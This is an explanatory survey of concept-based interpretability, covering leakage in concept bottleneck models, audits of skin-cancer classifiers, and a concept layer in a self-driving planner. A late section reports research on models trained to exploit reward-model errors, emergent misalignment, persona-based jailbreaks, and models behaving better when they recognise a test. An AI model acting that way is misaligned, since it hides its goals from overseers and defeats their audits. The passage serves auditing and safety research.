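Checking whether a concept prediction depends on the right part of the image requires a locality test. To test wing colour, the tester covers the wings in each photograph and runs the encoder again. If the encoder predicts the same colour with the same confidence, it must be using something else in the image. Covering the beak, by contrast, should not affect the wing colour prediction. The test is easy to run on CUB because body parts are marked in its images. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, Raman and colleagues found in 2025 that concept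 representations may not reflect where a concept is in the input.

A model may fail a locality test because of how the test alters the image. Covering a wing with a grey box creates a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the encoder may react to the box. Blurring the region or pasting in a wing of another colour provides a useful check. How much a failure matters also depends on the user. A birder may not mind if the model infers wing colour from the beak when the wings are hidden, but she would mind if it reported the inferred colour when the wing was in plain view.

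### Blocking or penalising leaks

Kalampalikis and colleagues reduce leakage by restricting which concepts can affect which classes. An expert draws a graph, and the model removes every connection that isn't in it. On the clothing data, this is what happened to the soft-valued model without a side channel:

| Restriction | Task accuracy | Surplus over true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Only links between concepts restricted | 90.3% | 30.3 points |
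| The same, with exclusive concepts forced to compete | 67.6% | 7.6 points |
| Only links from concepts to classes restricted | 57.3% | 0 |

In the second row, the values of mutually exclusive concepts must sum to 1, so they can carry less extra information. The restriction in the third row removed the surplus completely, presumably because a T-shirt's score could no longer depend on the exact values for "shoes" or "accessories".

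They conclude that restricting the links between concepts and classes prevents all leakage. The experiment supports this for the clothing data, but it isn't true in general. In the opening example, "striped" is a legitimate concept for both species, so an expert would allow both links, and the difference between 0.95 and 0.75 would still leak.

Another option is to measure leakage during training and penalise it directly. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, published such a loss in March 2026:

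$$L_{\text{leak}} = \left(\frac{T_i}{H(Y)}\right)^2$$

This penalty is CTL without the maximum, squared, so it also penalises a predicted concept that contains too little information about the label. They estimate the surplus $T_i$ from smooth curves instead of a histogram because training needs a gradient. Their model, f-CBM, also replaces the linear label predictor with one that learns a curve for each concept and class, so that the encoder is less likely to compensate for a predictor that is too simple.

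One of their examples of the loss's effect is a model that sorts news articles into sports, music, food and technology. The concept "athletic performance" correctly had its highest values for sports. But early in training, its values also differed clearly between music, food and technology, although nothing about athletics distinguishes food from technology. Later, when the concept predictions had improved and the leakage loss had taken effect, the distributions for these three classes were almost the same.

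On these news articles, adding the loss reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy only from 98.2% to 98.0%. The comparison with an independently trained CBM is less clear, especially for the bird photographs, where they used 15 of CUB's species:

| Data and backbone | Black box: accuracy | Independent CBM: accuracy | Independent CBM: CTL | f-CBM: accuracy | f-CBM: CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
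| News, CLIP-base | 98.5% | 97.3% | 0.027 | 97.7% | 0.005 |
| News, CLIP-large | 98.5% | 97.9% | 0.025 | 98.2% | 0.004 |
| CUB, CLIP-base | 91.3% | 66.2% | 0.032 | 79.3% | 0.026 |
| CUB, CLIP-large | 95.8% | 72.3% | 0.025 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

The last row contradicts Moreau and colleagues' claim that f-CBM has far less leakage than every competitor on all data sets and backbones, and f-CBM's lead in the row above is small. On CUB, f-CBM is better described as a compromise that is 13 points more accurate than the independent CBM and 10 to 12 points less accurate than the black box.

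A model trained to minimise a score will tend to do well on that score even if the underlying problem remains. This loss would not penalise the two-concept example above. The intervention test is more convincing because it is separate from the loss. On the news articles, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy consistently rose as the researchers replaced predicted concepts with reference values. The independent CBM improved at first and then got slightly worse, and a model trained with a temporary side channel got worse. However, starting accuracies were near 98%, which left little room for improvement.

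The reference values are also a limitation because they came from similarity scores computed by other networks. Any information about the class in those scores counts as part of the "true" concept, so the leakage measures can't detect it. Comparing the model with one built on random words, as described earlier, can at least show whether the concept names matter.

### The checks to run

No single test detects every kind of leakage, but most tests are easy to run once a model and a set of hand-labelled test pictures are available.

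| Check | Sign of a problem | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with the best predictor from true concepts | The model is more accurate | The check can't detect anything if the true concepts determine the label |
| Replace all predicted concept values with true ones | Accuracy falls | The label predictor may be unused to values of exactly 0 and 1 |
| Take only pictures that show a concept and predict the label from the concept's value | The result is better than guessing | The label predictor may ignore these differences |
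| Compute CTL and ICL | The scores are clearly above 0 | Gains and losses can cancel, and combinations of concepts can leak |
| Round the values to 0 or 1 and retrain the label predictor | Accuracy falls | Rounding also discards honest uncertainty |
| Cover the part of the picture that shows the concept | The concept value doesn't change | The covered picture is unusual |

The third check is the most direct. Among striped animals, the true value of "striped" is always 1, so if its predicted value helps identify the species, it contains extra information. The check also works for several concepts at once if enough pictures share the same true values for all of them. It can then detect leaks that appear only when the predicted values are combined. This check shows that the extra information is available, while the second and fifth checks show whether the label predictor uses it.

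Passing the intervention check means little for a model with a side channel, which has to be tested with the channel switched off first.

If the checks find leakage, the best fix depends on the cause. When a concept is missing and an expert can name it, adding it is the best solution. In the stripes example, the missing concept might be "faint stripes", and adding it would let users see and dispute a difference that was hidden. If the label predictor is too simple, a more flexible one may remove the need for leakage. A penalty or hard values make sense when the explanation has to be complete and some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

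### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embedding models, argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as harmful. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Real sets of concepts are therefore usually incomplete, and a model that uses only those concepts has to be inaccurate. He proposes keeping the extra information and controlling where it goes.

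He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Assume that each concept's representation $\hat{C}_i$ consists of a part $\bar{C}_i$ that an intervention changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone. $R$ is all the remainders together, and the subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The first condition, sufficiency, is

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

This means that the remainders contain everything in the input that helps to predict the label and isn't in the concepts. The second, localisation, is

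$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The part an intervention changes should add as much information about the label as the true concept would, given everything else. Otherwise the model could store a copy of "black wings" in the remainder and predict the label without using the value the birder corrects.

To encourage both, he adds an intervention loss to the training:

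$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\ y\big)\big]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the encoder's output after replacing every concept with its true value. In the stripes example, both species then have a value of 1. If the label predictor receives nothing else, it can only guess, and the loss can't fall below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the model also has an unnamed unit, training can move the difference between the species into that unit, which the replacement doesn't change. The loss then approaches zero.

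He proves that minimising this loss produces sufficiency, but the proof assumes that interventions are already localised. He hypothesises that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value directly is simpler than encoding the same concept again somewhere else. In an experiment that supports this, he trained an ordinary network without any concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values as part of the intervention loss. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

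The main test used only 7 of CUB's 28 attribute groups, which contain 22 concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid CBM trained with the intervention loss, with 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 concepts. The model with minimal leakage was an independent CBM.

| | Leaky hybrid | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Units shared with an independent CBM among the five largest weights per class | 4.31 | 4.45 |

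The 4.45 in the last row is the overlap between two independent CBMs trained from different starting values. For a hybrid without the intervention loss, the overlap was only 2.01. Corrections also worked better in the leaky hybrid than in the independent CBM, whereas earlier hybrids hardly responded to them. Similar patterns appeared on four other tasks. On one of them, a scene data set with only about 20 pictures per class, he switched off 75% of the unnamed units at random during training to keep them from memorising the pictures.

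These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. Espinosa Zarlenga is also right that critics should define "interpretable" before claiming that leakage destroys it. His case that the explanations are as good is weaker.

He argues that no concept-based model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. This seems to confuse the prediction with the true label. The independent CBM's concepts account for what the model predicted, even though they can't fully account for the bird's species. A reader with the 22 values and the weights can recalculate the model's answer exactly, even when it is wrong. For the hybrid, the reader would also need 500 unnamed numbers.

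This difference can be measured by how well someone can predict a model's output from its named concepts, which is a clear, falsifiable criterion. Suppose 47.6% is about the best accuracy anyone can get from the 22 named values. The hybrid is right 73.3% of the time, so anyone who predicts its output from those values alone must mispredict it for at least a quarter of the photographs. Otherwise, their predictions would be right more than 47.6% of the time. The true limit may be higher, because the exact values can contain extra information too, but the hybrid is still very likely less interpretable by this criterion.

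The overlap of the largest weights shows that named concepts have most of the largest individual weights, but many small weights on unnamed units can add up to a larger contribution. If five concepts had weights of 2, 500 unnamed units had weights of 0.1, and every concept and unit had a value of 1, the concepts would contribute 10 to the score and the unnamed units 50. Reporting the total contribution of each group would show which contributes more.

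Leaked information can also become harmful when the data change, as the leakage poisoning in noisy photographs showed. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this risk, and the related one that a model may learn spurious features. He leaves the second aside because all neural networks can learn such features, but many people use a bottleneck because they want to notice them. If the 500 units respond to the water behind a gull, none of the 22 concepts will show it.

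Whether leakage is harmless therefore depends on what the model is used for. A birder who wants accurate identifications and a way to add her own observations is better off with the hybrid. An auditor who must determine why a model rejected a particular case needs the independent CBM or a better list of concepts.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a model without leakage may use only one of several sets of concepts that would predict the label equally well. Suppose a species always has both black wings and a hooked bill, and no other species has either. One label predictor could give "black wings" a weight of 3 and ignore the bill, and another could do the reverse. The two are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, and each explanation is faithful to its own model. They may disagree on a photograph of a bird with a damaged bill. Correcting the wing colour would change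 only the first model's prediction.

Many different models can explain the same data almost equally well, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents a method for finding such alternatives among concept bottleneck models. The method rewards models for representing the concepts differently, to find distinct ways of solving the same task.

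According to the paper, retraining a model from new random starting values to look for alternatives often produces models with similar representations. The overlap of 4.45 out of 5 between Espinosa Zarlenga's two independent CBMs is consistent with this, since two random choices of five from 22 concepts would share only about 1.1 on average. Agreement between a few retrained models is therefore weak evidence that no other explanation would work.

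A developer who finds several equally accurate models can let experts choose the one whose concepts make the most sense to them. The existence of such models is also a reason not to read a bottleneck's weights as facts about birds. If one good model relies on the wings and another on the bill, the data don't show which feature matters, and somebody has to find photographs in which the wings and bill suggest different species.

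## Looking for failure modes before a model is deployed

An auditor tries to find the inputs on which a finished model will fail, so that somebody can fix the model or restrict its use. Concepts are useful for this because a description such as "treats purple ink as a sign of melanoma" also applies to photographs nobody has tested. The main difficulty is that the auditor may not think to check for ink.

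### The auditor's procedure

Suppose the model sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. A reasonable audit has five steps:

1. With a dermatologist, the auditor lists the concepts that should affect the prediction, such as an irregular pigment network, and those that shouldn't, such as ink marks, rulers and the colour of the lighting.
2. She tests the model's sensitivity to every concept on both lists, at several layers and with the controls described earlier. It is also a fault if the model ignores a concept it should use.
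3. She mines the pictures the model gets wrong for concepts that are on neither list.
4. She turns each finding into a prediction about new pictures.
5. She tests the prediction on pictures she hasn't used in the earlier steps.

A good prediction includes a number and a comparison. For example, she might predict that purple ink will turn at least 20% more benign predictions into malignant ones than a grey mark of the same size. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" that measures this. For an artefact $c$ and a class $j$, it is

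$$P\big(\hat{y}(x + c) = j \mid \hat{y}(x) \ne j\big)$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class of a picture without the artefact and $\hat{y}(x+c)$ is the predicted class after adding it. If ink changes 60 of 200 benign predictions to malignant, the score is 0.30. If the grey mark changes 10, its score is 0.05. The difference is 25 points, so the prediction was right.

The third step can miss serious faults, because a fault that produces correct answers on the test data leaves no errors to mine. If nearly every melanoma in the test set has ink around it, relying on ink improves the model's test results. The auditor should therefore also mine correct predictions, and preferably use pictures from another hospital. Finding rare faults requires large samples. If a fault affects 2% of pictures, a random sample of 50 has only a 64% chance of containing an affected picture.

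If the auditor finds a fault, the developer can try to retrain the model to rely on better concepts. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) reviews methods for this. After retraining, the auditor has to repeat the tests, since the model may have learned a different shortcut.

### What five skin-cancer classifiers respond to

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* is the most thorough audit of this kind in dermatology. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers, including two consumer smartphone apps, without starting from a list of concepts. They trained generative models to alter a photograph of a lesion until the classifier's prediction changed. For each original, they produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant.

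Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which. They chose the picture that looked more like a melanoma, then described the differences in their own words, which let them report features that nobody had thought to list. The researchers used both dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument, and clinical images, taken with an ordinary camera.

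| Feature | Typical effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for one classifier on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | More benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones |
| Pinker surrounding skin | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Darker surrounding skin in clinical images | More malignant |

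Dermatologists also use the first two features. DeGrave and colleagues found no medical literature establishing the features of the surrounding skin as common signs of melanoma. Some could still be informative, since hair gives a clue about where on the body the lesion is. The exception in the first row was ModelDerm, whose developers had trained it only on clinical images.

The researchers then tested the effect of pinker skin directly. It often looked like a change in lighting or colour balance, so they shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the altered pairs had suggested. This is strong evidence that the pink tint affects the predictions, because the test didn't depend on the generative models. The evidence for the other features is weaker because no available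 method could reliably change a feature such as a pigment network without changing the rest of the image.

The effect of darker skin is worrying but harder to interpret. It was most prominent in a classifier trained only on pictures of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues point out that their generative models may mix skin tone with lighting, so the classifier might respond to either. Photographing the same lesions under different lighting would help separate the two. If the predictions hardly changed, lighting would be a poor explanation.

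How often the dermatologists noticed a feature also doesn't measure how strongly it affects a prediction. A generative model may tend to make changes that are easy to draw, and a subtle change can have a large effect without anyone noticing it. A feature missing from the results could therefore still affect predictions.

### Finding likely faults in the training images

An auditor can sometimes predict a fault from the training data alone. MONET, a system from the University of Washington and Stanford, scores skin images for medical concepts without hand-made labels. It builds on CLIP and compares images with text in the same way. The Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) reports that the researchers trained MONET on over 100,000 pairs of dermatology images and texts.

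The researchers used MONET to compare benign and malignant pictures in the ISIC collection, which has over 70,000 images and is often used to train skin-cancer classifiers. Pictures with orange stickers next to the lesion were mostly benign, probably because doctors often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be benign. A classifier trained on these pictures might learn to treat a sticker as a sign that a lesion is benign and miss a melanoma next to one. An auditor can test whether a particular classifier does this by adding stickers to pictures of melanomas.

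*Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, a post by MONET's developers, reports that the relation between concepts and malignancy also differed between the sources that make up ISIC. These differences help predict failures at a new hospital, so an auditor should check early any concept that is associated with malignancy in one source and with benign lesions in another.

MONET is better at comparing large groups than at judging single pictures. On 21 concepts with labels from dermatologists, its average AUC was about 0.77, so given one picture that shows a concept and one that doesn't, it ranks them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Random errors mostly average out over thousands of pictures, but a larger collection wouldn't correct a systematic error, such as if MONET scored orange skin as an orange sticker.

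### Which change would correct an error

For a single mistake, the auditor can ask which concept she would have to add or remove for the model to get the answer right. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, turn this question into an optimisation problem. They first train a CAV for each concept in a "bank" of 168, such as snow, fence and blurriness. For a misclassified picture with activations $a$ and true label $y$, they then look for the amounts $w_i$ that minimise

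$$L\Big(y,\ t\big(a + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde{c}_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \sum_i |w_i| + \beta \|w\|_2$$

Here $t$ is the rest of the network and $L$ is the usual loss for a wrong label. The vector $\tilde{c}_i$ is the CAV of concept $i$, scaled so that one unit is the largest amount of the concept found in the example pictures. The last two terms keep the changes few and small. The method also limits each $w_i$ to a realistic range and doesn't add a concept that is already present or remove one that is absent.

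Suppose a network that distinguishes dogs from cats is given an image of a dog on a lawn, and its score for "dog" is 1 lower than its score for "cat". The loss is about 1.31. If adding half a unit of "snow" raises the dog score by 2, the loss falls to 0.31 and the prediction becomes correct. If adding half a unit of "muzzle" raises the dog score by only 0.25, the loss falls to 1.14. The method therefore gives "snow" a large positive value, which suggests that the network associates dogs with snow.

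The main experiment used 20 networks with a planted fault. Each had learned to recognise five animals from 750 pictures in which one animal always appeared with the same object or setting, such as dogs with snow. The researchers then applied the method to 50 misclassified pictures of that animal without the object or setting, and checked whether the missing concept was among the top three explanations.

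| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| Full method | 95% |
| Testing each concept separately | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% |
| Full method on a network without the planted fault | 4% |
| Random choice | 2% |
| Sensitivity to a small step, as in TCAV | 0.3% |

The last row is a good reason not to diagnose individual errors by ranking their gradients. It isn't a fair test of TCAV, which combines the signs of many sensitivities and wasn't designed to explain single pictures.

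The false alarm rate is 4% overall but varies widely. For birds and water, the method put "water" in the top three for 66% of the pictures even on the network without the planted fault. That network may have learned to associate birds with water anyway, or the "water" direction may simply make pictures look more like birds. An auditor could find out by comparing the network's accuracy on birds with and without water.

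The ranking also doesn't show how serious a fault is. Dogs in snow and elephants near buildings both had a perfect detection rate, but accuracy on dogs fell from 76% with snow to 12% without it, while accuracy on elephants fell only from 82% with buildings to 72% without them.

Abid and colleagues also tried the method on real medical models. One identified skin conditions and had trained on 259 pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin but only 24 on dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified test pictures of the condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would help most. Another model had learned to detect collapsed lungs from frontal chest X-rays, and for all 150 side views it misclassified, the concept "lateral view" got the most negative value.

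These diagnoses are plausible, and clinicians agreed with them. However, the researchers had put both concepts in the bank, and counting the training pictures would have revealed both gaps. To see what happens when nobody has anticipated the problem, they removed the planted concept from the bank and repeated the animal experiment. For dogs with beds, the top suggestions included "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard", which point clearly to a bed. For cats with mirrors, they were "inside arm", "headlight", "door frame", "countertop" and "bathtub". An auditor might guess from these that the setting is a bathroom, but would be unlikely to think of a mirror.

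The method sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan" for skin diseases, and Abid and colleagues say that a user can easily discard such artefacts. Discarding them is risky in an audit, because an odd suggestion may be the only trace of a fault that nobody expected. It's worth looking at the pictures behind a suggestion before dismissing it.

### Faults nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal unexpected faults. They trained networks on hand and knee X-rays and on dog photographs, and planted one of three artefacts in a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

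When the researchers tested for the tag or the stripes by name, TCAV detected that the faulty networks relied on them. It was poor at detecting the blur, even when they tested for it. They then simulated an auditor who doesn't know about the artefact and tests only legitimate clinical concepts. The distributions of TCAV scores for the faulty and normal networks showed no statistically significant difference. A test with so few concepts has little power, so this result doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but it would have given an auditor no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

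They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible artefacts and left the others uninformed. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
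|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject the faulty model. Without a warning, TCAV and heat maps made people slightly more cautious about it, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop a deployment. The study therefore supports using TCAV to confirm a suspicion about a visible artefact, but gives little evidence that people will discover a fault by browsing explanations.

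*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal an unknown artefact and argues, more optimistically than Adebayo and colleagues, that some may. Even if it is right, this doesn't fully answer them. An explanation can contain enough information for an algorithm to tell faulty networks from normal ones, even if a person looking at it would notice nothing wrong. An auditor also usually has only one network and no normal copy to compare it with.

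Mining is the obvious remedy for an incomplete list, and it sometimes works, as with ACE's basketball jerseys. But it can find an artefact only under certain conditions:

- The pictures have to contain it. An auditor who mines clean X-rays from her own hospital won't find the tag that another hospital added to the training data.
- It has to vary enough to get a direction of its own. A small tag in 1% of the pictures may explain too little of the variation to be among the first 25 directions.
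- Somebody has to recognise it. A group of pictures with blurred backgrounds may look like an ordinary group of dogs, and the auditor may name it after the breed.

The easiest step is to compare the training data with the auditor's own pictures and look for concepts that are common in one and rare in the other. She should do this whenever possible. If she finds an important direction in the network's activations that she can't name, she can show the pictures that activate it to people who know how the images were made. A radiographer, for example, is more likely than a software engineer to recognise the mark of a particular scanner. If nobody can name the direction, she can still remove it and measure how the predictions change.

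A clean result does not prove that the model is safe. Mining adds concepts to test, but the longer list will still miss some faults. An audit should therefore include ordinary accuracy tests on data from new places, which can reveal a fault even when its cause is unknown. None of DeGrave and colleagues' five classifiers performed satisfactorily on the one data set known not to overlap with their training data.

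### Forecasting what fine-tuning will do

Fine-tuning a language model, or training it further on new data, raises a similar problem because it can change the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. A "persona vector" is a direction in the model's activations that represents a character trait such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains how to obtain one from a written description of the trait. An automatic procedure produces responses that show the trait and others that don't, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets.

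Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), also used it to forecast the effect of training data. For each prompt $x_i$ in the data, they compare the response $y_i$ that the model would learn from with the response $y_i'$ that it already gives:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\big] \cdot v$$

Here $a$ is the average activation over a response and $v$ is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If three training responses have readings of 4, 3 and 5 on "flattery" and the model's own responses have readings of 1, 2 and 1, then $\Delta$ is about 2.7, and we would expect the model to flatter more after training on this data. In the experiments, $\Delta$ correlated strongly with how much of the trait the models showed after fine-tuning.

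This comes close to what an auditor wants, because the forecast is made before training and can turn out to be wrong. But it covers only the traits someone has described, so a low $\Delta$ for flattery, malice and making things up doesn't predict whether training will change any other trait.

An SAE can suggest traits that aren't on the list. OpenAI used one to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that one SAE direction, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" direction, was the most effective at steering the original model towards such behaviour. It activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded strongly to prompts that try to get around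 a model's safety training by giving it a different character.

The name has better support than most SAE labels because the evidence covers both the inputs that activate the direction and its effect on the output. But the researchers already knew about the misalignment when they looked for its cause. A developer could check the direction after every round of fine-tuning the next model as a useful warning sign of this kind of failure, though another kind might not activate it.

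### A blind audit with a known answer

A good way to test an auditing method is to hide a fault in a model and see whether auditors can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling the teams what was wrong.

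Three teams found the hidden objective. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The SAE let auditors search for directions connected with suspicious responses and look up the training texts that activated those directions. The fourth team failed to find the objective when it could only talk to the model, without access to its internals or training data.

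This result is more encouraging than Adebayo and colleagues' study, but the conditions were much more favourable. The teams knew they were looking for a fault, and they were specialists with far more time. It's also unclear how much the SAE helped, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained texts about the errors the model had learned to exploit. A fairer test of SAEs would give one group of teams the internals and another the training data. Four teams and one planted objective are too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed.

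Developers have also begun to use internal directions when testing models before release. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic looked for representations connected with recognising that a situation is a test. Suppressing these representations made misaligned behaviour more common in some cases. A model may therefore behave well in an audit partly because it recognises the audit, and tests that examine only its answers could easily miss this.

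### Concept tests in a safety argument

In safety engineering, a developer has to present a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Schwalbe and Schels proposed in 2020 that concept analysis could supply some of this evidence for neural networks in cars, under the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. For a pedestrian detector, one claim might be that the network represents heads, arms and legs, and that it uses them sensibly. A probe can provide evidence that the network represents these body parts, but showing that it uses them sensibly requires the causal tests described earlier.

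Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) went further and checked whether a network's concepts agree with its output. They attached concept detectors to existing object detectors without changing them, and expressed background knowledge as rules, such as "where there is a head, there is a person". Since the detectors give degrees of confidence, the rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one common version, the truth of "if $h$, then $p$" is

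$$\min(1,\ 1 - h + p)$$

If the network is 90% confident of a head but only 20% confident of a person, the rule that a head implies a person has a truth value of 0.3. The system can treat such a low value as a warning. In experiments, broken rules helped find detection errors.

This is a good use of named concepts because engineers can check the rule on every new image, including after deployment. They can also report a number, such as the share of missed pedestrians that the rule catches. But the concept detector reads the same activations as the person detector. If fog hides the pedestrian from both, $h$ and $p$ are both close to 0, the rule is almost fully satisfied, and the system gives no warning.

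## Helping an operator foresee a model's errors in use

Even a careful audit will leave some faults in a model, and once the model is in use, an operator has to catch them. The operator might be a safety driver in a self-driving car or a doctor reading a model's diagnosis. Both need to know when the model is about to make a mistake, early enough to act, but neither needs a full account of the network.

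The most realistic test of whether concepts help an operator foresee a model's errors used the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional installed in a real car. *Nature* published the work in 2026. The numbers below come from an earlier version, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024).

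### A concept layer inside a finished planner

The planner is the part of the car's software that decides where to drive. It receives the objects detected by the perception system, along with the map and the route, and works in four steps:

1. It encodes the scene as a list of numbers.
2. It generates $k$ candidate trajectories.
3. It combines the scene with each candidate $i$ to get a list of activations $z_i$.
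4. A final layer scores each candidate by how closely it resembles human driving, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The planner learned to do this from 80 hours of expert driving. CW-Net freezes the first three steps and replaces the final layer with a concept classifier $C$ and a new scoring layer $R'$:

$$r'_i = R'(C(z_i))$$

The researchers train the two parts together. $C$ learns to predict labels for types of situation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". $R'$ learns to choose the trajectory that the original planner would have chosen, so it should also copy the planner's faults, which the operator needs to know about. A dashboard shows the concept values as percentages.

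In simulated driving, CW-Net's results differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. Its concept classifications were much weaker, with an average accuracy of 54%, recall of 77%, precision of 23% and F1 score of 0.31 across the concepts. The low precision means that when the classifier reported a concept, it usually did not match the label. The published version may well do better. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

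### Three surprises on the test track

Kenny and colleagues describe three situations in which an experienced safety driver misunderstood why the car had stopped.

| Where the car stopped | Driver's first guess | Concept reading | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near parked cars, just before a pick-up and drop-off zone | The zone | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The driver moved the car away from the parked cars. The reading fell and the car drove on |
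| Next to a traffic cone | The cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the stop, with no vehicle ahead | The researchers removed the cone. The car stopped in the same place |
| In front of a cyclist | The cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | A later analysis found that the planner had not taken the cyclist into account. Rule-based safety systems had stopped the car |

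The cone test is the most convincing because the researchers changed the one thing the driver blamed. The car's speed and the concept reading were almost the same over time with and without the cone. The distances between the two runs were 1.6 and 1.12, compared with an average above 200 for random events. But the test doesn't show what at that spot did make the planner react as if a vehicle were there. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why a scene resembles its training examples of stopped vehicles. A driver who has seen the reading therefore knows to expect phantom braking, but not where it will happen next. She may get a brief warning, since the reading rose before the car stopped.

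The cyclist test matters most for safety. In the first runs, the car always stopped, so the driver had good reason to trust it. As he noticed that the cyclist reading stayed near zero, he began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. His caution was justified, because the planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist.

A low reading for the cyclist concept is weak evidence on its own that the planner ignores cyclists, because the concept classifier may be bad at detecting them. Suppose the driver thinks the planner is equally likely to ignore cyclists or take them into account. If the classifier detects 90% of the cyclists that the planner responds to, and gives a low reading 99% of the time when the planner ignores them, a low reading raises the probability that the planner ignores cyclists from 50% to about 91%. If the classifier never detects cyclists, the probability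 stays at about 50%.

The classifier in the 2024 version was close to the second case, with an F1 score of 0.00 for cyclists on the test data. Kenny and colleagues suggest that it may have had too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the loss function meant to help with rare concepts didn't work. Only the later analysis established that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists. The explanations gave the researchers a reason to look for this fault, but MIT News goes too far in crediting them with revealing it.

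An engineer could also have found the same reason without a track test involving a cyclist. An F1 score of 0.00 for such an important concept means either the planner or its display has a serious gap, and somebody should find out which before driving the car towards a cyclist.

All three cases come from a small number of drives, and Kenny and colleagues selected them because the explanations had proved useful. Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, adds in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the team used an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps. A planner with many faults is a good choice for a demonstration, but we can't infer from these cases how often the display would help or mislead an operator when the planner rarely fails.

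### How causal the explanation is

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the scoring layer receives only the concept values. This is true of the design, and it is an advantage over a text generator that invents a reason afterwards. But an explanation can be faithful even when a concept value is wrong. If a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" helps cause the planner to brake, an explanation that cites the value is faithful even if there is no stopped vehicle.

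It is less clear that a concept's value means what its name suggests. Like other jointly trained bottlenecks with graded values, CW-Net can leak information through its concept values. The planner's task also encourages leakage, because the planner has to choose between trajectories in a single scene, while the concept labels describe the type of situation. Suppose a stopped vehicle is ahead and the planner can either brake or continue. If the concept values described only the scene, they would be the same for both trajectories, the two scores would be equal, and the planner couldn't choose.

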